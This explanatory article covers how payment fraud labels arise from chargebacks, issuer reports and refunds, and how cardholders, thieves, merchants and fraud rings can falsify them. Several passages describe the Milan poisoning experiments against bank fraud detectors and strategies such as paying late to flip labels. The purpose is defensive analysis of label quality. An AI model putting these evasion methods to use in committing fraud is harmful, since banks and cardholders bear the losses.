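Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains that, at authorisation, the merchant's acquirer asks Mastercard which bank issued the card, and Mastercard's system runs security checks. If the issuer declines the payment, there is no charge to dispute later.

After approving a payment, the bank may notice a theft before the customer does. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a second round of screening, in which models examine completed payments and investigators check the alerts. If the bank doesn't notice the theft, the label depends on the cardholder reading the statement. Cardholders can also mistake a legitimate payment for fraud, and Visa's *Other Fraud* lists a confusing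 merchant name among the common causes of fraud disputes.

When a cardholder complains, the issuer can open a chargeback, which Visa calls a dispute. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Each has a reason code, which usually determines the fraud label.

Visa's fraud codes begin with 10. Valitor, an acquirer, lists 10.3 for fraud with the card present and 10.4 for fraud with the card absent, as in an online purchase. Code 10.5 refers to Visa's fraud monitoring programme, so it describes how a case arose, not the type of theft. Mastercard's main fraud code, 4837, means "No Cardholder Authorisation". According to *Mastercard transactions*, a guide from another acquirer, Elavon, it covers both card-present and card-absent payments, so a bank cannot tell from the code alone whether a theft happened online or in a shop.

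Labels taken only from fraud codes can miss fraud. Visa's codes 13.4 and 13.5 ("Counterfeit Merchandise" and "Misrepresentation"; Visa, 2024) cover cases where the merchant may have cheated the customer. In guidance for acquirers, Visa also notes that subscription disputes often arrive as "Cancelled Recurring" rather than under fraud code 10.4. If a thief starts a subscription with a stolen card and the issuer uses "Cancelled Recurring", the bank does not label the transaction as fraud.

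Treating every chargeback as fraud would be worse, because many reason codes concern faulty goods, missing refunds or processing errors. In Elavon's figures, fraud code 4837 accounted for 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, and some of the other 59% would have carried other fraud codes.

A cardholder has limited time to dispute a payment. Elavon lists a limit of 120 days from the transaction for code 4837 and for Visa's code 10.3. Midmetrics, a chargeback software vendor, confirms the same limit for 10.4. According to Chargeflow, another vendor, the 540-day limit that merchants sometimes hear of applies only to some cases of delayed delivery, such as travel booked in advance.

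Issuers also report fraud to the card network, separately from disputes. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) describes two Visa data feeds, TC40 for "undisputed fraud" and TC15 for all disputes. TC40 is Visa's name, though Dhama attributes it to Mastercard. Visa uses both feeds to calculate the ratio of a merchant's fraud and disputes to its settled payments.

A bank that uses only chargebacks will miss some of the fraud in the issuers' reports. One reason is 3-D Secure, an identity check during online checkout that can shift liability for fraud away from the merchant. Perseus Payments' *Defense Requirement* (2024) explains that code 10.4 applies to card-absent payments where liability has not shifted. If a thief passes the check, the issuer may bear the loss without filing a chargeback, and a bank that labels by chargebacks will mark the payment as legitimate. Combining reports with disputes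 reduces this problem, but the bank must match them to the original payments to avoid counting the same theft twice.

### The merchant's reply and the ruling

A merchant can contest a dispute with what Visa calls compelling evidence, which is information that attempts to prove that the cardholder or an authorised user received the goods or otherwise benefited from the payment. Visa (2023) introduced a stronger rule for code 10.4, called Compelling Evidence 3.0, which took effect in April 2023. Under this rule, suitable evidence that the cardholder or an authorised person took part makes the dispute invalid.

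To use it, the merchant needs at least two earlier payments by the same cardholder with the same payment method, settled between 120 and 365 days before the dispute, according to Perseus Payments. The time limit for disputing payments that old as fraud has passed, Midmetrics points out, so the cardholder can't undermine the evidence by disputing them too. Visa accepts earlier payments that had a non-fraud dispute, but excludes any with fraud activity.

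This rule can remove false fraud labels for established customers but not for new ones, because a merchant has no earlier payments to cite when a cardholder falsely disputes a first purchase. False labels may therefore last longer among new customers, even if those customers are no less honest than established ones. Visa has also revised the rule. RapidCents, a payments vendor, reports that the revision applies to disputes processed from 24 October 2026, so labels from before and after that date may have different error rates.

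The same evidence can produce different records depending on when the merchant submits it. A merchant who submits it through Order Insight, a service for answering disputes before they begin, can stop Visa's system from creating the dispute. The payment then keeps its default label of "legitimate". If the merchant submits the evidence later, the record will contain a chargeback and then a reversal. A bank that reads only the chargeback will label the payment "fraud".

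Elavon has 30 days after receiving a Visa fraud dispute to open pre-arbitration, the stage where the two banks try to settle the case. The issuer has 30 days to respond, and Elavon then has 10 days to escalate the case to arbitration, where Visa decides. If the cardholder disputes the payment 120 days after making it and both banks use all their time, arbitration begins on day 190.

Mastercard's process starts with a 72-hour period in which the merchant and cardholder can settle informally before Mastercard passes the chargeback to the merchant's bank (the acquirer), according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. The merchant's side then has 45 days to submit a formal reply, called a second presentment. Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process* notes that the 45 days include the filing date and that the acquirer needs part of that time to review and send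 documents.

Vendors disagree about the next stage for code 4837. According to payabl., Mastercard has required pre-arbitration since April 2020, while ChargebackStop says the issuer may skip it and go straight to arbitration. Mastercard's dispute team makes the final ruling in either case.

Many disputes are too small to justify paying for arbitration. Chargeflow puts Visa's arbitration fee at $600, about ten times the price of the €59 game. A merchant may also lose to a cardholder who lied by missing the deadline to respond. According to Chargeflow, the processor Adyen gives merchants 9 days to respond to disputes on payments processed locally in the US and Canada, and 18 days elsewhere.

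A dispute ruling decides who bears the cost, not whether a thief used the card. Visa tells merchants they can answer a dispute by showing that they already refunded the payment or that it passed Verified by Visa, an identity check. Neither fact rules out theft, so "merchant won" is good evidence of a legitimate payment only when the merchant won by showing that the cardholder took part.

In Valitor's system, a case gets the status code CBWON if the issuer accepts the merchant's evidence, but CHBWON if the merchant wins at arbitration. A program that checks for only one of these codes will leave some overturned disputes labelled "fraud".

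### What happens to 10,000 frauds

Dhama's invented example, introduced earlier, starts with 10,000 frauds among a million payments. Only 2,300 of the frauds end up with correct labels, because 4,000 are declined, 2,000 go unreported, 1,500 are labeled late and about 200 are labeled wrongly.

In percentages, 60% of frauds pass authorisation, 66.7% of those lead to a report, 62.5% of the reports arrive in time, and 92% of the labels that arrive are correct. Multiplying the four gives 23%. The true fraud rate is 1%, but the correct fraud labels cover only about 0.23% of all payments. (Dhama gives about 0.24%.)

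Errors in the labels that arrive account for the smallest loss. Correcting all 200 would give the bank 2,500 correct labels, while waiting for the late reports would give it 3,680, even at the same error rate. But if the bank waited, the model would have to learn from older payments while thieves change their methods. The labels that arrive are also unrepresentative, and Dhama expects them to favour easily recognised fraud from banks that report diligently and quickly.

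The example leaves out a large source of false fraud labels. Dhama includes friendly fraud among the causes of the 200 errors, but when the target is third-party fraud, those disputes come from the 990,000 legitimate payments, not the 10,000 frauds. If 0.1% of the legitimate payments led to fraud disputes that arrived in time, they would add 990 false fraud labels to the 2,300 correct ones. About 30% of the recorded frauds would then be false.

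### Five ways a fraud label can arise

Fraud labels arise in different ways, so one set of percentages cannot describe every type of fraud. Dhama sorts more than 30 types into five classes.

| Class | Example | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Victim-reported | A thief buys a laptop online with a stolen card number | The cardholder notices and disputes the payment |
| Adversarial | A cardholder buys a game and then claims not to have | The person who is lying files the dispute |
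| Deferred | A fraudster builds up credit under an invented identity, spends it all and disappears | The lender writes off the debt |
| Acquirer-observed | A merchant runs hidden transactions through a fake shop | The acquirer's monitoring uncovers the scheme |
| Victim-authorised | A romance scammer persuades someone to send money | The victim or a bank recognises the scam |

To compare the first two classes, Dhama imagines a card theft and a false dispute at the same merchant, for the same amount and at the same time of day. The theft has a 60% chance of approval, a 75% chance of a report and an 85% chance that the label arrives in time, so the bank observes a label for about 38% of such thefts. The purchase the cardholder will dispute looks ordinary and has a 98% chance of approval. After that, its "fraud" label depends mainly on whether the cardholder decides to lie. These numbers are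 also illustrative, but the difference between the two cases is why a correction for unreported thefts would make little sense for false disputes.

Deferred fraud may produce no fraud labels for months. In one of Dhama's examples, a fraudster uses an invented identity to make fifty small purchases over six months before taking the money. Until then there is no victim to complain, so a chargeback-based system records each purchase as legitimate. Dhama argues that during this phase no model that uses data from only one account at a time can do better than guessing, and that a bank must look for links between accounts.

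He reaches a similar result for victim-authorised fraud if fraudulent and legitimate payments have the same distribution of features. That condition is strict, because if scam victims more often send unusually large amounts or pay new recipients, and the bank records those features, a model can learn from the difference. Authorised scams also fit poorly under a code such as "No Cardholder Authorisation", and many involve bank transfers, which card chargebacks do not cover.

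The taxonomy compares fraud types on five properties, including who commits the fraud, who produces the label and when anyone could observe it. Two types belong to the same class only if they match on all five. Dhama proves that the classes are complete and that none can be merged. But the proof depends on how he describes the known types, and a new kind of fraud might need a sixth class.

He also proves that estimating fraud rates separately for each class is more accurate than using one set of corrections for all classes. But in practice, two payments with identical features can belong to different classes. To separate them, a bank needs to know who reported the problem and why.

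### How long labels take to arrive

Label maturity is the share of eventual labels that have arrived after a given number of days. *TRIDENT-Seq* gives measurements from Ant International, a payments company, for payments made in April and May 2026.

| Days after payment | Chargebacks and bank-reported fraud combined | Chargebacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | About 64% |
| 60 | 85.7% | 85.3% |
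| 90 | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| 120 | 98.3% | 99.4% |

For chargebacks alone, 99% of the observed labels had arrived by day 119, which fits the networks' 120-day limit for fraud disputes. The combined labels took until day 135 to reach 99%, probably because some bank reports arrived after the chargeback window had closed.

The percentages count only labels that Ant International had received when it extracted the data in October. Any later labels would lower them, and unreported frauds do not appear in the data. Labels for the April payments also had about a month longer to arrive than those for the May payments, which may help explain why the combined labels took 148 days to reach 99% for April but only 124 for May.

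A bank can easily mistake labels that haven't arrived yet for a drop in fraud. Suppose each day's payments eventually produce 200 fraud labels. With the delays in the table, payments made 30 days ago would have only 131 of those labels, an apparent fall of about a third. A model trained on those payments would be taught that the other 69 frauds were legitimate. In Dhama's example, 62.5% of reports arrived in time for training, close to the 65.5% that arrive within 30 days here. Waiting 90 days for labels would leave only about 240 of his 4,000 reports late, instead of 1,500.

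Older data give much shorter delays because they measure how long the bank took to block a card. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the bank had blocked 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. Investigators can block a card long before a chargeback arrives, but blocking it does not establish which of its recent payments were fraudulent.

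An average delay can also hide large differences between groups of payments. Dhama notes that delays vary by issuer, region and transaction type, and warns that an attacker could concentrate on the groups where labels arrive slowest. A bank should therefore measure maturity separately for each major group.

### What a label record should keep

A label record should keep the source, event, time and reason for every change, and add later reversals without overwriting earlier entries. Suppose someone buys the €59 game on 1 March, and the bank's target is third-party fraud. The record might look like this:

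| Date | Source | Event | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Issuer | Approved the payment | None | Legitimate by default |
| 20 April | Cardholder, through issuer | Disputed the payment | Visa 10.4 | Fraud |
| 21 April | Issuer | Reported fraud to Visa | Card-absent fraud | Fraud |
| 15 May | Merchant, through acquirer | Sent evidence | Two earlier payments, in October and November | Fraud, contested |
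| 10 June | Issuer | Accepted the evidence | Cardholder took part | Legitimate |

The recorded source shows whether the label came from a cardholder, a bank or a merchant, each of whom may have reasons to mislead. For a label from an investigation, it should identify the team and the rule or model that opened the case. The recorded reason should include the original code as well as the bank's interpretation, so that staff can recalculate labels if the target changes. The record should also give the grounds for any reversal, because a refund has different implications from proof that the cardholder took part.

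Each entry needs the date of the event and the date the bank learned of it. Without the second date, nobody can reconstruct what the bank knew when it trained a given model. "Legitimate by default" should also remain distinct from "legitimate after review", since the first may mean only that no one has complained yet.

The record also needs an identifier that connects all these entries to the same payment. Mastercard is introducing the Transaction Link Identifier, which PayPal says must stay with a transaction throughout its life. The deadline for compliance is 1 December 2026. For older payments, a bank may have to match amounts, dates and merchant names, which is another way a dispute could be attached to the wrong purchase.

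With the full history, the bank can explain why the model trained on 1 April treated the game purchase as legitimate, the 1 May model treated it as fraud, and the 1 July model treated it as legitimate again. The history also shows that the fraud report of 21 April is still in the file. If the bank's software labeled a payment "fraud" whenever either feed contained a report, the July model would repeat the error, even though the issuer has accepted that the cardholder bought the game.

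## How customers, fraudsters and merchants can falsify payment labels

A bank can record every dispute accurately and still train on false labels, because the labels depend largely on what cardholders, fraudsters and merchants do. A cardholder can get a legitimate payment labeled as fraud by disputing it. If a victim doesn't notice a theft, the fraudulent payment is labeled legitimate. The same can happen if a merchant refunds a fraudulent payment after a complaint but before a formal dispute. None of them needs access to the bank's database, as an insider would.

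### How common false disputes are

Most published figures on first-party misuse come from companies that sell ways to prevent or contest disputes, and they disagree widely. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) has some of the most detailed recent figures. For the report, the research firm B2B International surveyed 1,278 people who handle payments and fraud for online merchants in 37 countries in November and December 2025. On average, respondents attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse and put the cost of resolving each such dispute at $82. Two Visa businesses co-sponsored the survey, and one of them, Verifi, sells tools for preventing and resolving disputes.

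The 17% is down from 20% in each of the two previous years, although 64% of respondents said that misuse was increasing. The drop may partly reflect a change in the sample, as Visa included more merchants from Europe and Latin America this time and fewer from North America, where the estimate is still 21%. Visa also appears to have swapped two definitions. It describes first-party misuse as abuse by a customer after receiving a product, and uses "refund/policy abuse" for false card disputes. If respondents saw the definitions in that form, some may have answered about the wrong kind of abuse.

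A separate report on Visa's site puts first-party fraud at 14% of all chargebacks that financial institutions initiate, including those about faulty goods, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the merchants' estimate of 17%. According to Datos Insights data in Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?*, about 45% of merchants' chargebacks involve fraud by either a thief or a cardholder. On that basis, 14% of all chargebacks would be about 31% of the fraudulent ones, nearly twice the merchants' estimate.

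Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026) gives much higher figures. The merchants it surveyed put friendly fraud at 43.8% on average. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) puts the number of merchants at more than 250. Chargebacks911 considers the 43.8% too low, citing 75% from Visa and 86% from its own data. It manages chargebacks for merchants, so it benefits if they think the problem is large, and its clients may have more false disputes than other merchants. The company describes the 43.8% both as a share of chargebacks and as a share of chargeback losses, which would differ if people lie more often about expensive purchases.

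If only 45% of chargebacks involve a fraud claim, friendly fraud can make up 75% or 86% of all chargebacks only if it includes disputes filed for other reasons. A common example, reported by 52% of merchants in Visa's survey, is a false claim that goods never arrived. Such a claim would normally get a non-fraud reason code, so it would not create a false fraud label. FF News' *The Majority of Merchants Challenge Fraudulent Chargebacks — But Rarely Win* also reports a figure of 45%, from a Chargebacks911 survey, but that is the share of chargebacks that came from misuse or abuse by customers, whereas Mastercard's 45% includes thefts.

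To see what these estimates would mean for a model, suppose that 200 of 100,000 payments carry a fraud label. Suppose also that the bank is looking for third-party fraud and has missed no thefts, and that each percentage applies to its fraud labels.

| False share of fraud labels | False fraud labels | ε01 | Measured recall of a perfect theft detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 34 | 0.03% | 83% |
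| 43.8% | 88 | 0.09% | 56% |
| 86% | 172 | 0.17% | 14% |

The error rate among legitimate payments stays below 0.2% in every row. But a bank that does not know which row applies to it cannot tell whether a measured recall of 56% comes from a poor detector or from dishonest customers.

Some false disputes are honest mistakes. In a survey of 3,500 consumers by Mastercard and Datos Insights, nearly half said they had disputed a charge that they later realised was legitimate. In the report on Visa's site, 10% to 16% of consumers admitted to disputing payments they had made, either to avoid paying or because they were short of money. People may be reluctant to admit lying, so the true share could be higher. Mistaken and deliberate disputes create the same false label, and according to Digital Transactions, Visa's definition of friendly fraud also covers unintentional disputes.

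Repeated disputes may help a bank tell false claims from genuine ones. A poll by the payments company emerchantpay, reported in Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months*, found that 38% of people who had reported a legitimate payment as unauthorised had done so more than twice. A bank can search its own records for customers who file repeated disputes, although somebody whose card details keep leaking will also file several.

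### Dhama's dispute game

Dhama models a dishonest dispute as a gamble. A cardholder has bought something, received it, and is deciding whether to claim that a thief made the payment. The expected gain from disputing is

αa − c − βp,

where a is the amount paid, α is the chance of getting the refund, c is the cost of filing in time and trouble, β is the chance that the issuer identifies the dispute as false, and p is the penalty, such as losing the account. The gain from staying silent is zero.

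People do not calculate this exactly, so Dhama turns the gain into a probability of disputing:

false dispute rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain/T)).

The constant T describes how loosely people follow their interests. If T is very small, almost everyone disputes when the gain is positive and almost nobody does when it is negative. If T is very large, the share of people who dispute approaches 50% whatever the gain.

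In Dhama's example, the purchase costs $200, a dispute succeeds 85% of the time, filing costs $5, the penalty is $2,000 and T is 50.

| | Detection at 0.15 | Detection at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected refund | $170 | $170 |
| Filing cost | −$5 | −$5 |
| Expected penalty | −$300 | −$40 |
| Expected gain | −$135 | $125 |
| False dispute rate | 6.3% | 92.4% |

The gain is zero when detection is 8.25%, so the rate of false disputes changes fastest around that point. A fall in detection from 15% to 10% would raise the rate from 6.3% to 33%.

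The assumed success rate has some support. FF News reports that merchants win 18% of the chargebacks they contest, so the cardholder keeps the refund in up to 82% of those cases and in any the merchant does not contest. The low filing cost is also plausible, since Mastercard's research with Javelin found that 77% of merchants think disputing has become too easy, though merchants are not neutral on this. The penalty and T are illustrative, and losing a dispute is much milder than a $2,000 penalty.

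The resulting rates are far too high to describe all payments. If 0.2% of payments were thefts and cardholders falsely disputed 6.3% of the rest, a bank would have about 31 false fraud labels for each theft. The merchants' estimate of 17% implies roughly one false label for every five thefts. Dhama describes the 6.3% as a share of legitimate transactions, but his formula applies only to the class of payments at risk of a false dispute. If 1% of legitimate payments were in that class, 100,000 payments would produce about 63 false disputes at the higher detection rate and 922 at the lower one. With 200 reported thefts, false disputes would make up 24% or 82% of fraud labels, which happens to be close to the range of industry estimates.

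### Can a bank tip from few false disputes to many?

Dhama presents the two columns of his example as two equilibria, where neither side would want to change its behaviour. The example does not establish this, because he puts 0.15 and 0.02 into the formula without deriving them from the issuer's choices. If both were equilibria, a network could stay at 6.3% for years, then move to 92.4% after a temporary disturbance and remain there.

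When he does describe those choices, they have the opposite effect. The issuer weighs the cost of accusing honest customers against the cost of paying false claims. As liars make up more of the people who dispute, an accusation is more likely to be correct, so the issuer should do more to detect false disputes. More detection then discourages false disputes, and a feedback loop of this kind has exactly one equilibrium.

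If, for instance, detection is always half the false dispute rate and Dhama's other numbers stay the same, the only equilibrium is a false dispute rate of about 22.6%, with detection at 11.3%. If fewer people lied, detection would be too weak to deter the rest, and if more lied, it would deter some of them.

There are two stable equilibria only if false disputes weaken detection, a premise Dhama adds in a later proposition. This could happen if the issuer trains its detector of false disputes on old dispute records. Those records label every false dispute the issuer believed as a genuine theft, so the detector would tend to classify similar disputes as genuine too. If detection fell linearly from 0.15 to 0.02 as false disputes rose from 6.3% to 92.4%, both ends would be equilibria, with a tipping point at about 53%. The rate of false disputes would fall back to 6.3% from below that point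 and climb to 92.4% from above it.

Dhama proves that there is only one equilibrium if p/T multiplied by the steepness of detection's response to false disputes is below 4. He says there can be several when the response is steeper, but the direction of the response also matters. In the example where detection is half the false dispute rate, the product is 20, yet there is still only one equilibrium because detection rises with false disputes.

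It is hard to say which premise fits real banks better. Mastercard's *Chargebacks*, based on research with 300 executives at large merchants and issuers, supports the premise that detection weakens. It says that consumers go straight to the issuer in 75% of disputes, so the issuer has to decide without all the facts. But an issuer can count how often each customer disputes payments, and merchants can send evidence that the customer received the goods. Errors in old fraud labels don't make either source of information worse.

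Detection could also stay low regardless of how many people lie. Mastercard notes that issuers must take all disputes seriously or risk breaking regulatory requirements. Dhama assumes that the issuer pays for false refunds, but the merchant often bears the loss after a successful chargeback, which gives the issuer less reason to investigate. If detection stayed at 0.02, the false dispute rate would be 92.4% even without a tipping point. A bank that saw disputes surge would therefore need to find out whether its detector had got worse or had always been weak.

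In Dhama's example, removing the $5 filing cost would raise false disputes only from 6.3% to 6.9% with detection unchanged, or to about 7.3% with the straight-line fall in detection. Both figures are far below the tipping point, so his warning that one-click dispute buttons could push a network into the bad equilibrium is less certain than it looks. In the same example, better detection and a credible penalty would affect false disputes much more than the filing cost does, though neither would deter a customer who has forgotten a purchase.

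A fraud ring trying to corrupt the model would want the false labels as well as the refunds. In the earlier example of two segments, it took 101 false disputes to make the safer one look riskier. On Dhama's numbers, those disputes would lose the ring about $13,600 on average if the probability of detection were 0.15, but would earn it about $12,600 if the probability were 0.02. Measures that deter people who lie only to get refunds would therefore also make this attack expensive. The industry surveys describe people who want their money back, so they are not evidence that anyone files disputes to change a model.

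### How an unnoticed theft becomes a legitimate label

A theft can be labelled "legitimate" without anyone lying to the bank after the payment. If the model approves the theft and nobody reports it, the payment keeps that default label and enters the next training set as an example of normal behaviour.

Thefts mislabelled as legitimate can lead a bank to approve payments that the thief has not yet tried to make. Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of a transfer from past transfers within €200 of the same amount, and the bank stops any transfer with an estimated fraud rate above 20%. The data contain 40 past transfers within €200 of €1,000, and 10 are recorded as fraud, so the estimate is 25% and the bank stops transfers of €1,000. Transfers of €850 have a lower estimated rate and go through. If 15 thefts of €850 then go unnoticed and are recorded as legitimate, the group around €1,000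 will contain 55 transfers with 10 recorded frauds. The estimate falls to 18.2%, and after retraining the bank approves transfers of €1,000, although the true fraud rate among those 55 transfers is 45%.

An unnoticed theft can also make the next one harder to detect, even if the model is never retrained. Fraud models often compare a payment with the customer's history, such as the average amount sent to the same recipient in the past month. Once the bank records a theft as legitimate, the payment becomes part of that history, and another payment to the same recipient looks less unusual.

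Zeng and colleagues write in their survey that disguising fraud as normal activity shifts the model's boundary and lets illicit transfers through, while making normal activity look fraudulent can overwhelm compliance staff with false alarms.

### The Milan poisoning experiments

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Their attacker has taken over customers' online bank accounts but cannot edit labels. The bank assigns the labels according to whether its detector flags a transfer.

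The legitimate transfers were real and came from two of the same Italian bank's datasets, covering 2012–13 and 2014–15. The frauds were synthetic, except for the real ones in a file of 627 transfers. The researchers added enough synthetic frauds to bring fraud to about 1% of the newer dataset, which contained 475,767 transfers. They used the newer dataset for the bank's detectors and gave the older one to the attacker.

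The simulated attacker builds a substitute for the bank's detector and uses it to screen possible thefts. The attacker attempts the thefts that look ordinary to the substitute, then waits for the bank to retrain its detector before attempting larger ones. Each attack targeted thirty victims over two months. The experiments covered six detectors and three attack strategies, and the results for each combination were averaged over three runs.

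The results below are for detectors that retrained every two weeks and had no special defence. A victim counts as protected if the detector flagged at least one theft from their account, after which the bank froze the account.

| What the attacker knows | Victims protected | Total stolen from 30 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the victims' past transfers | 54–91% | €41,995–€349,876 |
| Also the detector's features and retraining schedule | 53–90% | €50,892–€388,342 |
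| Everything about the detector | 0% | €213,026–€1,029,231 |

Paladini and colleagues say in their introduction that the bank detected attacks with partial or no knowledge "between 55% and 91% of the time". These percentages refer to victims, and the detector often flagged an account only after the attacker had taken money from it. The average loss per victim ranged from about €1,400 to €12,900.

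Knowing the features and retraining schedule did not consistently help the attacker. The bank's choice of detector mattered more. An attacker who knew nothing about the system and used the most aggressive strategy stole €65,107 when the bank used a random forest and €349,876 when it used a support vector machine. The zeros in the last row of the table follow from the set-up, because an attacker with an exact copy of the detector submits only thefts that the copy has already approved.

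### How much of the damage came from false labels?

The experiment shows that a patient attacker can steal a lot despite these detectors, but how much the false labels contributed is less clear. Paladini and colleagues did not report a run in which the bank never retrained, which would have separated the effect of retraining from the effect of disguising thefts well. The amount stolen per week generally grew, but the attacker was programmed to try to steal more over time, and earlier thefts also altered the victims' histories.

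The attacks added few false labels. The poisoning rates in the study work out to between 55 and 114 missed frauds on average for an attack with partial or no knowledge, or at most 0.024% of all transfers. The dataset contained roughly 4,850 recorded frauds. The detectors gave recent transfers more weight, so the missed frauds had more influence than their number suggests, but so few probably did not change the whole model much. They could more easily have changed its treatment of the victims' accounts.

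Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most tests. If false labels were driving the thefts, one might expect more frequent retraining to help the attacker. It almost doubled the amount stolen when an attacker with full knowledge faced the neural network, but it did not help against the other detectors.

The simulation also does not model victims reporting thefts. An account becomes protected only when the detector flags a theft, so a customer could lose thousands of euros over two months without complaining. Real customers would report many of these thefts, which would stop the attack and replace the false labels with correct ones. The attack seems most realistic for accounts whose owners rarely check them.

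Other features of the set-up have less predictable effects. The attacker had data from the same bank, which would be hard to get in practice. But the detectors had unusually high false alarm rates, flagging 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, and a bank that tolerated fewer alarms would probably let more thefts through. Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the detector on imitation attacks.

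*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022) extended an earlier version of the research at the same university. The thesis tested eight types of detector and 15 victims per attack. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the detection rate was 0% to 50%, compared with always above 58% in the earlier work. Ventura's attacker could control more details of each transfer and combined several models to screen the transfers.

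The results depended heavily on where the money went. An attacker with full knowledge and a cautious strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which the detectors scored as more suspicious. These results support the Milan group's claim that such attacks can work, but they are not an independent replication, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment on another bank's data.

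A more recent test better isolates the effect of missed fraud labels, although it does not simulate a thief who adapts. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) mixed frauds into a pool of cases that its detector assumed to be legitimate, then refitted the detector and its threshold. On the XBlock dataset, detection of one type of disguised attack fell from 80.5% to 39.0% when frauds made up 10% of the pool, while detection of three other types stayed at 100%. On the Reddit dataset, detection of the same attack barely changed, from 65.5% to 66.0%, and detection of the other three stayed at 92% or higher.

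The AUC on XBlock remained at 0.99 throughout, while false alarms fell from 4.6% to 2.7%. This suggests that the hidden frauds made the detector flag fewer cases but had little effect on how it ranked them. A bank watching AUC and false alarms would have thought the detector was improving. At the natural level of contamination, where frauds made up 0.8% of the training pool, the detector caught the disguised attack slightly more often than with a clean pool, so a few missed frauds did no visible harm.

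### Paying late to change a label

Some online shops label an order as fraudulent if the buyer doesn't pay for it. Help Net Security's 2021 article *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* points out that the buyer can then change the label to "legitimate" by paying late, and that customer support can be another way to change it.

The article describes a small experiment on generated data with two simple models. The experiment used gradient ascent to find the most harmful training examples. Adding 100 of them cut a linear regression model's accuracy from 91.5% to 56%, not much better than guessing, and a support vector machine's from 95% to 81.5%. Creating a backdoor took only 21 examples for the regression model and 12 for the support vector machine.

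These results are weak evidence about real shops, where 100 orders would be a tiny part of the data. The experimenters also created the harmful examples directly, so they did not test whether a buyer could produce them by paying late or contacting support. The attacker would need to know a lot about the model and would have to pay for the orders they wanted labeled legitimate.

Late payments can let an attack pass label checks. If the target is whether the shop eventually gets its money, then "legitimate" is the correct label for an order paid late. An attacker could pay late for a set of suspicious-looking orders, teach the model that such orders are safe, and then stop paying. Every label would be accurate when the shop trained the model, so an audit that compared labels with payments would find nothing wrong. The shop would be more likely to notice if it kept the original due dates and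 looked for groups of related accounts that all paid late.

### Refunds that prevent a chargeback

When a customer complains about an unknown charge, the merchant can refund it immediately and avoid a dispute. This is often sensible because a refund may be cheaper than a dispute, even when the merchant is certain that the customer is lying. Refunding the €59 online game, for example, costs less than the $82 that merchants report spending on an average first-party misuse dispute. According to Visa's report, merchants can trigger refunds through Verifi by hand or by rule.

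A refund made before a dispute begins prevents a false fraud label if the cardholder is lying, but it can leave a real fraud labelled as legitimate if a thief made the payment. Suppose 100 customers complain of fraud, 83 of them about real thefts and 17 falsely, and merchants refund 40% of each group this way. The bank would then receive about 50 correct fraud labels and 10 false ones. The false share would still be 17%, but 40% of the thefts would be missing from the fraud labels.

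Refund rules are unlikely to treat all complaints alike. A merchant that automatically refunds complaints about payments under €100 will remove the fraud labels from small thefts but not large ones, and a model trained on the result will underestimate the risk of small payments. Thieves often test stolen cards with small purchases, so the missing labels may be particularly useful.

Merchants also have a reason to refund customers who complain if their fraud and dispute figures are approaching a card network's limit. A dishonest merchant could refund anyone who complains about hidden or invented charges, so that few disputes reach the bank. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens or how many fraud labels refunds remove. The bank can still recover some of these labels, because a customer who reported the theft to the issuer may appear in the issuer's fraud reports even without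 a chargeback. Otherwise, the only trace is a full refund soon after the purchase with no return of goods, and ordinary cancellations look the same.

### Attacks where labels arrive slowly

A thief can benefit from a false label that lasts only a few months. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model after 30 days and has two customer groups with 10,000 payments each. The slower group has 200 thefts, but only 30% of their fraud labels have arrived. The faster group has 150 thefts, and 80% of their labels have arrived. The bank sees 60 frauds in the slower group and 120 in the faster one, so the group with a third more theft appears half as risky. Even if the missing labels all arrive later, thieves can exploit this underestimate in the meantime.

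Dhama's clearest example is the bust-out, the invented-identity fraud described earlier, which gets no fraud label until the lender writes off the debt. In Dhama's illustrative figures, the bank gets a timely label for about 50% of frauds that victims report but only 2% of deferred frauds such as bust-outs. A ring with 100 invented identities that each made 50 small purchases would add 5,000 payments labeled legitimate to the training data before causing any loss.

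Whether those 5,000 labels are false depends on what the model is meant to predict. If the fraudsters paid every bill during the build-up, the purchases cost the lender nothing, but they were still part of a fraud. The lender must decide whether a write-off should also change the labels of the earlier purchases. If it relabels only the final purchases, the next model will still learn that the build-up is a sign of a good customer.

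Bust-out fraud is a known practice, and its labels arrive slowly because of how it works. Dhama argues mathematically that it affects models, but does not show that fraudsters choose targets because of label delays. To do that, they would need to know which groups have slow labels. Banks do not publish this information, though a fraud ring could learn something from how long its own accounts survive.

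### Who can change a label, and what it costs

The last column of this table separates what people have observed in the field from what researchers have shown only in simulation or argued from theory.

| Actor | Label changed | Cost to the actor | Trace left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder seeking a refund | Legitimate to fraud | Filing time and the risk of losing the account | Repeated disputes, proof of delivery or use | Field: surveys and admissions, with widely varying estimates |
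| Fraud ring disputing its own purchases | Legitimate to fraud | Purchases, failed disputes and closed accounts | Disputes concentrated at a few merchants, links between accounts | Theory only, as a deliberate attack on a model |
| Thief using a victim's account | Fraud stays legitimate by default | Smaller thefts at first, time spent waiting | Victim's complaint, new recipients, growing amounts | Theft: field. Effect on retraining: simulation |
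| Buyer who pays late | Fraud to legitimate | The price of the orders | Payment after the due date, linked accounts | Harm from poisoned orders: simulation. Late payment as the method: untested |
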